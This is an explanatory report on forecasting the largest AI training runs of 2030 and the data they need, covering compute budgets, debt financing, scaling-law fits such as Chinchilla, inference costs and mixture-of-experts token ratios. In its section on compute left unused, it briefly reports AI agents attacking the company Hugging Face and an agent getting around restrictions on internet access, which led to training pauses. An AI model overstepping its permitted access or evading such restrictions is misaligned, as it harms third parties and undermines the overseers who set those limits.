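### When budgets stop growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) looks at the cost of the hardware behind a single frontier model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. Nesov calculates that the newer system has about 160 times the computing speed of the older one, or growth of 3.55x a year.

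Cheaper computation accounted for about 1.4x of this growth each year, and larger budgets accounted for the rest. A frontier training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, an increase of about 2.35x a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

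If budgets stop growing after 2028, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves. From 2022 to 2028, the computing speed of training systems would have increased about 2,000-fold. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Commenters on the post thought this too pessimistic. One argued that chip production would keep growing about 1.3x a year and hardware would improve 1.2x a year, for combined growth of 1.56x a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Others expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing those margins entirely would cut the cost of a system by 60% at most and shorten the 22 years by less than three.

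Whether budgets stop growing depends mostly on revenue. As AI companies mature, You and Bye suggest, revenue growth might slow from 3x a year to 2x, then 1.5x, then 1.2x to 1.3x. Revenue would then rise from $105 billion a year in August 2026 to about $315 billion in 2028 and $490 billion in 2030. If OpenAI and Anthropic each earned half, a $140 billion system in 2028 would cost either of them nearly a year's revenue, and a $770 billion system in 2030 would cost about three years' worth. If revenue instead tripled every year, it would reach $2.8 trillion by August 2029, and a $770 billion system would be affordable.

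### Borrowing against future revenue

Developers can order a system before they have the money to pay for all of it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a data center program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from making the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

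Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise and with a lower claim on repayment. They charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

Developers borrowed a further $15.2 billion to pay for five data centers. They borrowed against the rent they expect from Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply the sites to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

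Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence supports this for the next year or two, but is much less informative about 2030. A $770 billion system would cost about 15 times as much as Anthropic borrowed. Most of the lenders also relied on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, whose own businesses depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its payments when used chips were losing value and its guarantors were earning less.

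### Compute that developers choose not to use

Safety problems can also keep a developer from using compute it has paid for. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

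Short pauses barely affect a long-term forecast. If training compute grows 4x a year, a two-week delay makes the largest run on a given date about 5% smaller, while a six-month delay would halve it.

Longer pauses would be expensive, because several of Anthropic's largest contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the compute. A company that paused alone would also fall behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that it won't slow frontier development on its own. A pause long enough to change the outlook for 2030 would therefore probably require an agreement among developers or government action.

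### The largest run of 2030

The next table compares possible training runs in mid-2030. The costs assume that the price-performance behind the Grok 4 estimate improves 1.4x a year.

| Path | Largest run, in FLOP | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year from Grok 4 | 1.6e30 | $400 billion |
| 4x a year from Grok 4 | 5e29 | $130 billion |
| Nesov's path, with flat budgets after 2028 | 1e29 | $25 billion |
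| Flat cloud spending after 2027 | 7e28 to 9e28 | $20 billion |
| 2.5x a year from Grok 4 | 5e28 | $13 billion |

The path with flat cloud spending uses the consensus reported by Vanguard. It assumes that manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and that sales then rise with cloud spending, while price-performance improves 1.3x to 1.4x a year. On this path, the world would have 300 to 360 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. A nine-month run using 2.5% of them, the same share as a frontier run in 2025, would reach 7e28 to 9e28 FLOP, and a run using 10% could reach about 3e29 FLOP.

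Available compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because companies would add chips every year and each new generation would deliver more computing power for the same money.

If a final run uses a tenth of a developer's yearly compute budget, the 4x path requires a budget of $1.3 trillion in 2030, more than analysts expect all the large cloud companies combined to spend that year. The two paths with flat budgets require $200 billion to $250 billion, about twice the average yearly cost of Anthropic's largest existing contracts. A run of around 1e29 FLOP in 2030 therefore looks affordable without a transformed economy. Reaching 5e29 FLOP would probably require AI revenue to keep growing at close to its recent pace, or a developer to devote a far larger share of its compute to a single model.

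## How much data does a given amount of compute call for?

A compute-optimal training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so its data grows roughly with the square root of its compute. A run of 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would call for about 41 trillion tokens. A run of 5e27 FLOP would call for about 130 trillion, and one of 2e29 FLOP, which looks physically possible by 2030, about 820 trillion. The last figure is extrapolated from experiments hundreds of thousands of times smaller and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size would have little effect on the loss, which changes very little near the best split of compute between parameters and data.

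### Finding the best split

The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β gives the loss for any number of parameters and tokens. If compute is fixed at C = 6ND, choosing N also determines D, which must equal C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger model shrinks the second term but increases the third, because fewer tokens fit into the budget. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

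αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best values of both:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b always add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. If α is larger than β, adding parameters reduces the loss due to limited model size faster than adding tokens reduces the loss due to limited data, so tokens have to grow faster than parameters. E doesn't affect how compute is split between parameters and tokens. A and B determine the best number of tokens per parameter for a given amount of compute, but not how fast parameters or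 tokens grow.

### The 2020 estimate: larger models, little more data

The first widely used estimate called for far less data. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that, with compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and process only 1.9 times as many tokens.

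Large models learned more from each token than small ones, so the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. For Gopher's budget, the 2020 formula gives a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on roughly 120 billion tokens. For 2e29 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' published formulas give only 4 to 11 trillion tokens, depending on which one is used.

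Several developers followed this approach. GPT-3, Gopher and three other large models of the time were trained on between 0.5 and 1.7 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had the lowest ratio, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results could not hold at every scale. If data grow as slowly as C^0.27, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss achievable with that much data. They estimated that this contradiction appears at about 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is only slightly more than Gopher used, so even by their own analysis, the 2020 law was not a reliable guide to runs of today's size.

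### The 2022 estimate: equal growth

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- From training curves. They trained each model size for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.50.
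- From fixed budgets. They fitted a parabola to the U-shaped curve for each of nine budgets and took its lowest point as the best model size. Tokens grew as C^0.51.
- From the loss formula. They chose the values of E, A, B, α and β that best matched the final losses, then calculated the optimum as above. Tokens grew as C^0.54.

All three approaches implied that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. For Gopher's compute budget, they gave an optimal model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla was at the upper end of that range and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is where the rule of thumb comes from.

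Hoffmann and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that was more controlled than the one between Chinchilla and Gopher. At 1e21 FLOP, the best model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under the new training-curve estimate. They trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They also repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other datasets, and parameters and tokens grew at nearly equal rates on these datasets too. Tokens grew as C^0.50 on web text from C4 and as C^0.47 on code from GitHub.

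At the highest compute budgets tested, the best model size had begun to grow more slowly than a power law. If this slowdown continued, the best models at frontier scale would be smaller than these exponents predict and would need more training tokens.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference mainly on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decay for runs of about 130 billion tokens and read off the loss at earlier points, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than shorter runs would have reached with a decay planned for their length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

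The explanation, though reasonable, accounted for little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the training procedure step by step. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. The corrections accumulate over the first four rows. The last row keeps the first two corrections but replaces the learning-rate decay with a constant rate.

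| Training procedure | Growth of the best model size | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the 2020 study | C^0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the model's last layer | C^0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | C^0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | C^0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune other settings, with no decay | C^0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88. They then arrived at 0.73 by estimating what would have happened with smaller batches.

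The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It takes up most of the computation in a very small model but only about a tenth in the larger ones tested. Leaving it out understated the size of small models and the compute they used, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute.

The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than some small models would ideally have trained in total. Those models had to keep training to get past it. This inflated the amount of data that small budgets seemed to need, which made the need for data appear to grow slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

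Batch size caused most of the remaining difference. A fixed batch of about half a million tokens left the smallest models with only a few hundred updates. When Porian and colleagues adjusted the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting to the size of each model, the exponent fell to 0.50, even though the learning rate did not decay during training. Extending their result to Chinchilla's budget gives a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size.

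*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* independently reached part of the same explanation, that some of the gap comes from the last layer. The reconciliation is convincing for the small models on which the 2020 law was based, but it is weaker evidence about frontier runs because all these experiments were much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. The findings of Porian and colleagues may also be somewhat circular, since they tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, though they checked for this and concluded that the effect was probably small.

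### The mistake in the formula fit

The estimate from the loss formula differs from the other two by more than you would expect from its exponent. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives about 60 tokens per parameter, while the others give 20 to 25. The gap widens at larger budgets.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the cause was the fitting, not the formula. They reconstructed 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. They then dropped five runs with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the formula.

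The original fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. This made the result so small that the program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

The early stop also explained a suspiciously precise result. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, when the 2022 study had probably used fewer than 500. Their corrected formula is

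L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these constants, a is 0.513 and b is 0.487, each with a standard error of about 0.02. For Gopher's budget of 5.76e23 FLOP, the optimum is 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. These values almost exactly match Chinchilla's, and the formula now agrees with the other two methods.

The corrected fit is also much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, their results were consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. If that range still held at 2e29 FLOP, the run would call for 370 to 1,150 trillion tokens.

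### Tests of the fits since 2025

More recent work has found weaknesses in the methods themselves. The fixed-budget method fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size, but the real curve is only approximately a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, the curve is lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true minimum.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, calculated that this error is only about 4% with Chinchilla's published exponents, even if the tested models range from 1/16 to 16 times the best size. Errors are larger when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. In the experiments behind Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, the fixed-budget method gives about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. When Czech and colleagues removed the budgets that were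 badly centred or had little curvature, the two methods nearly agreed.

They recommend fitting the formula directly, which works well if the formula is right. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) question whether it is in *Skaling*. In the standard formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Across 404 training runs from an earlier study, they found that parameters and data reinforce each other, so increasing both helps more than the formula predicts. The formula was accurate for balanced runs but off by several percent for models trained on far too many or too few tokens. The runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped from their fit were unbalanced in this way.

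Videau and colleagues propose adding one more exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is the standard formula. For fixed A, B, α and β, the optimum is the same for any positive k, because the loss is lowest wherever the sum inside the brackets is lowest. But fitting the formula with a different k gives different values of A, B, α and β, and so a different recommended split. In the paper's experiments, the gap between the two formulas' recommended tokens per parameter grew with scale, reaching a factor of 100 at frontier scale, and the new formula followed the measured optimum more closely.

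This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the standard formula, but it doesn't show that the new one is reliable at 2e29 FLOP. On three runs of about 1e22 FLOP, the new formula reduced the average error in predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7%. On seven large runs from the earlier study, it reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

Equal growth has some support from theory. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) derives a proportional relationship between data and model size for a network with a single hidden layer, which is far simpler than a transformer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both α and β to one third on theoretical grounds and finds that the resulting square-root growth fits the Chinchilla data well.

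Even if the exponents are exactly equal, the number of tokens per parameter has to come from experiments. With both exponents at one third, the optimum is D/N = (B/A)³, so a 10% error in B/A changes the recommended tokens per parameter by about a third.

The ratio may also depend on the text. Porian and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek found model size growing as C^0.58 on OpenWebText2, a dataset modelled on WebText2, and attributed this to the quality of the data. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.52 on the same dataset, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. Disagreements like this are common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to reproduce their results.

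Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore still a reasonable central estimate for ordinary text, but its apparent precision is misleading.

### From FLOP to tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 0.3D², so

D = √(C/0.3) ≈ √(3.3C).

The next table applies this to some of the training runs discussed earlier. It also includes two other growth rates, both starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. The exponent of 0.54 is the original result from the loss formula, and 0.46 is about one and a half standard errors below the corrected result.

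| Training compute, in FLOP | Parameters, in trillions, at 20 tokens each | Tokens, in trillions, at 20 per parameter (C^0.50) | If tokens grow as C^0.46 | If tokens grow as C^0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 (Grok 4) | 2.0 | 41 | 31 | 53 |
| 5e27 (Colossus 2 for 100 days) | 6.5 | 130 | 90 | 185 |
| 5e28 (2.5x a year to mid-2030) | 20 | 410 | 260 | 640 |
| 1e29 (Epoch AI's forecast for 2030) | 29 | 580 | 360 | 930 |
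| 2e29 (feasible by 2030) | 41 | 820 | 490 | 1,360 |
| 1.6e30 (5x a year to mid-2030) | 115 | 2,310 | 1,280 | 4,180 |

Data needs grow much more slowly than compute. If compute grows 5x a year, the number of tokens has to grow only about 2.2x a year, and if compute grows 4x, the number of tokens has to double. Going from Grok 4's compute to 2e29 FLOP is a 400-fold increase in compute but requires only a 20-fold increase in data. For the same reason, an error in a compute forecast leads to a smaller error in the data forecast. If the largest run of 2030 uses a quarter of the expected compute, it will need half the expected tokens.

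Errors in the exponent, by contrast, matter more the further a run's compute is from Chinchilla's. A run of 2e29 FLOP has about 340,000 times Chinchilla's compute, so raising the exponent by 0.01 adds 14% to the number of tokens. At Grok 4's compute, the same change adds 7%.

The methods also start from different numbers of tokens per parameter, which adds to the spread. Extending Hoffmann and colleagues' projections to 2e29 FLOP gives about 850 trillion tokens from the training curves and about 1,000 trillion from the fixed budgets. The loss formula gives about 2,400 trillion with its original constants and 670 trillion with the corrected ones. The original constants came from a fitting error, so the 2,400 trillion estimate can be disregarded. The other three estimates lie between 670 and 1,000 trillion, but they all use the same set of training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence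 than agreement among three independent studies would be.

These figures describe pretraining on text. If post-training used half of a 2e29 FLOP run, pretraining would need about 580 trillion tokens. Other kinds of data can have quite different exponents. Czech and colleagues cite a model of mixed audio and text for which β is 1.56 times α. The number of tokens needed would then grow only as C^0.39, so five times the compute would need 1.9 times the data.

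The figures also count tokens processed. They equal the number of unique tokens only if the model trains on each token once, which was true of nearly all the text in the 2022 experiments.

### The cost of missing the optimum

A developer can use many more or fewer tokens than the best number and need little extra compute to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed only 20% more compute. Their estimate of the best size was wrong, but later results have supported their finding that missing it moderately takes little extra compute.

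The corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a similar answer. Suppose that a developer keeps compute fixed but uses half the best number of tokens, which means training a model twice the best size. The part of the loss above E then rises by about 3%. With the best split at every budget, this part of the loss falls only as C^0.178, so a 3% increase is equivalent to losing about 16% of the compute. The same calculation for other ratios gives:

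| Tokens, relative to the best number | Tokens per parameter, if 20 is best | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.2 | 82% |
| One quarter | 1.25 | 49% |
| One half | 5 | 16% |
| Double | 80 | 16% |
| Four times | 320 | 48% |

With compute fixed, training on more tokens requires a smaller model, so the number of tokens per parameter grows with the square of the number of tokens. A fairly wide range of ratios around 20 is therefore nearly as good as 20, so developers can choose a ratio for other reasons, such as making the finished model cheaper to run.

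The 60% error that Czech and colleagues found in Llama 3's recommended number of tokens would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. By the corrected formula, Gopher was trained on about a quarter of the tokens it should have had, and a well-balanced model could have reached the same loss with half the compute.

The optimum is also hard to locate because the loss changes so little near it. At 1e21 FLOP, well within the range of the 2022 experiments, the corrected formula predicts that a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.015 higher. Kaplan and colleagues saw losses differ by around 0.05 between training runs of a very small model, so comparing one run at each size may not show which is better. Researchers need many runs at each budget, and even then small errors in the measured losses can move the estimated optimum considerably.

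A developer training a model with 2e29 FLOP could therefore fall well short of 820 trillion tokens and still get most of the benefit of its compute. With 410 trillion unique tokens, each used once, the run would match a well-balanced run with about 84% of the compute. With 200 trillion, it would match one with about half the compute. With 80 trillion, it would match one of about 3.5e28 FLOP, and more than four-fifths of the money spent on compute would be wasted.

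## Why do developers depart from the compute-optimal ratio?

Developers often train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, mainly because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Mixture-of-experts designs also raise the optimal number of tokens per active parameter, while better data can lower it. For the largest runs, developers could probably make efficient use of 1.5 to 4.5 times as many tokens as the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

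With r tokens per active parameter, D = √(rC/6), so quadrupling the ratio at fixed compute only doubles the tokens.

### The cost of serving a model

A developer pays for training once, but it pays for computation every time somebody uses the model. Processing a token for a user takes only a forward pass, or about 2N FLOP. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore add the two costs:

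total compute = 6ND + 2N × D_inf,

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. They fix the loss the model has to reach and look for the cheapest N and D that reach it. Extra parameters make both training and serving more expensive, while extra training tokens affect only training. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

αA/N^α = (1 + s) × βB/D^β, with s = D_inf/(3D).

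Here s is the compute spent on serving divided by the compute spent on training. If nobody uses the model, s is zero and this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition.

In one of the paper's examples, a model with 70 billion parameters trains on 4.26 trillion tokens and then serves 10 trillion. Training takes 1.8e24 FLOP and serving takes 1.4e24. A model with 41.6 billion parameters could reach the same loss by training on 7.92 trillion tokens. Training it would take slightly more compute, 2.0e24 FLOP, but serving would take only 0.8e24, so total compute would fall by 12%. The number of training tokens per parameter would rise from 61 to 190.

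The example starts at 61 tokens per parameter rather than 20 because it uses the original constants from the faulty 2022 fit. With the corrected constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. A developer that expected to serve 10 trillion tokens could match it with a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, or about 110 per parameter. This would reduce total compute for training and serving by 28%.

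The condition also implies that, for a fixed amount of training compute, serving multiplies the best number of training tokens by (1 + s)^(1/(α+β)), or about (1 + s)^1.4. If serving takes as much compute as training (s = 1), the developer should use 2.6 times as many tokens, which means about 140 tokens per parameter.

Serving can take much more than that. OpenAI used about half its compute for serving in 2025 and perhaps 5% for final training runs, so s may have been around 10. The rule would then give 29 times the usual number of tokens. No developer could easily find that many for a frontier run, and the formula is unreliable that far from the optimum. A developer may also care more about getting the best model from its training budget than about reaching a given quality with less total compute.

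Counting FLOP can understate the savings from a smaller model. A model generates output one token at a time, which can leave chips mostly idle. Sardana and colleagues repeated the first example assuming 50% utilisation in training and 1% when generating text. The cheapest model then had 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, or about 1,260 per parameter, and total cost fell from $51.5 million to $23.8 million. But 1% is a pessimistic assumption for a company that can process many users' requests together.

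They also tested whether small models keep improving with so much data by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as the ratio rose, though only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. Formulas fitted to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help, so the best amount of overtraining is probably somewhat lower than those formulas suggest.

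### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

Reasoning models strengthen the case for a smaller model because they generate many tokens before they answer, which raises the cost of serving. The average request in Sardana and colleagues' cost calculation has 285 tokens, including the reply. A request that needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning uses about as many tokens as 18 of these.

Some systems instead try a problem several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the loss formula:

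L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ, with k = C_inf/(2N).

C_inf is a fixed compute budget for inference, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts it can make. The researchers fitted this formula, and another that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the optimal model was much smaller and trained on far more tokens than under the 20-to-1 rule.

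Among models trained with the same compute, 2.56e19 FLOP, one with 37 million parameters was overtrained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it succeeded on 50% of questions with 27 attempts at each. The best model near the usual ratio had 455 million parameters and succeeded on 27% of questions with about two attempts at each.

Overtrained models did better on all eight tests, but this is weak evidence about frontier models. On three of the four tests that the team did not create, both kinds of model scored below 2% before further training. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. *Slowdown After 2028* points out that outside a test, there is often no way to tell which attempt is correct. The results are more relevant to tasks such as programming, where software can check each answer.

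Larger models may make better use of a single long chain of reasoning. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) prompted several of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models to give longer answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 20% to 70% for a model with 14 billion parameters, but only from 1% to 5% for one with 0.5 billion. The models were not trained with equal compute, so the experiment doesn't show which size is best for a given amount of training compute, but it suggests that developers can't assume a small model will make good use of extra reasoning.

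### Better and worse data

The best ratio also depends on the quality of the training text. Abnar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeepSeek, which found that developers with better data should spend more of their compute on larger models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says only that better data may have this effect.

Developers may depart from the compute-optimal ratio partly because the ratio changes with the quality of the text. If cleaner text reduced B, the constant in the loss formula's data term, by 10% and left the other constants unchanged, the optimal number of tokens would fall by 14% and tokens per parameter by 26%. In practice, cleaner text can change all the constants at once.

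By contrast, Meta's experiments for Llama 3 gave an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter at around 4e25 FLOP, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. Nesov suggests that the ratio might keep rising because average data quality falls as datasets grow.

The way Meta fitted its curves could also explain much or all of the apparent rise in the optimal ratio since Chinchilla. Czech and colleagues found that Llama 3's recommended number of tokens was 60% too high. With compute fixed, 60% more tokens means 2.6 times as many per parameter, so a direct fit would lower the ratio from 40 to about 16.

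The effect of lower-quality text also depends on whether all the text is worse or only the additional text. If the model learns less from every token, the developer needs more tokens. But developers probably use their best text first, as a commenter on Nesov's post argued, while scaling laws assume that all text comes from the same distribution. If only the additional text is poor, adding it helps less than they predict, and the developer may do better to use the compute for more parameters.

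### Why mixtures of experts use more tokens

A mixture of experts replaces some of a model's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Its sparsity is the share of experts that a token does not use.

Abnar and colleagues trained models with sparsities from 0% to 98% at five compute budgets between 3e19 and 1e21 FLOP. At every budget, the best sparse models had a lower loss than the best dense ones, in which every token uses all the parameters. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but used fewer of them for each token, so they processed more tokens for the same compute.

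This happens because inactive parameters add capacity without adding much computation. They reduce the loss caused by limited model size, so limited data becomes the larger problem and the developer should use more of its compute to train on additional tokens. If inactive parameters were as useful as active ones and α and β were equal, the best ratio of tokens to total parameters would stay at 20, and a model with one-eighth of its parameters active would need 160 tokens per active parameter. Inactive parameters are less useful than active ones, so the best ratio for such a model should be between 20 and 160 tokens per active parameter.

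The compute-optimal ratio for sparse models is uncertain. Nesov read the increase over the dense ratio from a chart in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, which has no table of these ratios. The increase can also be calculated from that paper's fitted loss formula, and from a similar formula by Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. The table shows how many times more tokens per active parameter a sparse model should use than a dense one.

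| Source of the estimate | One-eighth active | One thirty-second active |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's reading of the chart | 3 | 6 |
| Formula of Abnar and colleagues, at 1e21 FLOP | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Formula of Sarkar and colleagues, at 3.3e21 FLOP | 3.6 | 7.9 |

The formula from Abnar and colleagues explained only 68% of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit. The Amazon formula predicted losses much more accurately, but its experiments did not include dense models, so the comparison with a dense model is an extrapolation. Both teams found the effect in their own training runs, so its direction is well supported, but its size could be anywhere from a doubling to an eightfold increase for the sparsest models here.

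Hardware limits how sparse developers can make their models. When Sarkar and colleagues counted only FLOP, the sparsest model they considered, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive, always had the lowest predicted loss. But sparse models take up more memory, and the chips running them spend more time sending tokens to experts on other chips. In five days on a small cluster, models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive couldn't complete the planned computation. The best model for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model could reach in the same time.

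Very sparse models can also be worse at some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that such models did worse on reading comprehension tests than denser models with the same loss, perhaps because sparse models do less computation per token.

### Nesov's argument for an earlier data shortage

Nesov combines the Llama 3 result with the effect of sparsity to argue that developers will run short of text much sooner than the 20-to-1 rule implies. The argument in *Slowdown After 2028* goes as follows:

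- At the frontier, a dense model should train on 40 tokens per parameter.
- A model that uses one in 32 of its experts should train on six times as many per active parameter, or 240.
- A run of 4e27 FLOP, which Nesov expected to be possible in 2026, would then call for 400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would call for 115 trillion.
- A run of 5e28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would call for 1,400 trillion.

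For comparison, Nesov cites an estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected about 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text before 2023.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are uncertain. With 16 tokens per parameter for a dense model and the smaller of the calculated increases, the 4e27 FLOP run would need about 150 trillion tokens. With 40 tokens per parameter and the larger increase, it would need 460 trillion. The experiments on sparsity also stop at around 1e21 FLOP, so every version of this argument requires extrapolating by a factor of a million or more.

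Training on fewer tokens than the optimum may also waste little compute. If the loss of sparse models is as flat around the optimum as that of dense ones, a 4e27 run with 200 trillion tokens, half of Nesov's number, would waste only about 16% of its compute. With the same 200 trillion tokens, the 5e28 run would have one-seventh of the optimal number and would waste about 70% of its compute. Nesov's inference is therefore more convincing for the end of the decade than for 2026.

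A developer short of data can also choose a less sparse model. It would lose some of the efficiency of sparsity but would still be no worse off than with a dense model.

### Token counts in released models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish how much data they used. The token counts for the older small models come from Sardana and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues, and those for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout come from *Slowdown After 2028*. The count for Llama 3 405B is derived from its training compute, and the developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reported their own. The last column compares each token count with the count the 20-to-1 rule gives for the same compute.

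| Model, developer and year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens relative to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Meta, 2023 | 7 billion | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 3.8x |
| Llama 3 8B, Meta, 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 9.7x |
| Gemma 2 9B, Google, 2024 | 9 billion | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 | 6.7x |
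| Llama 3 405B, Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.4x |
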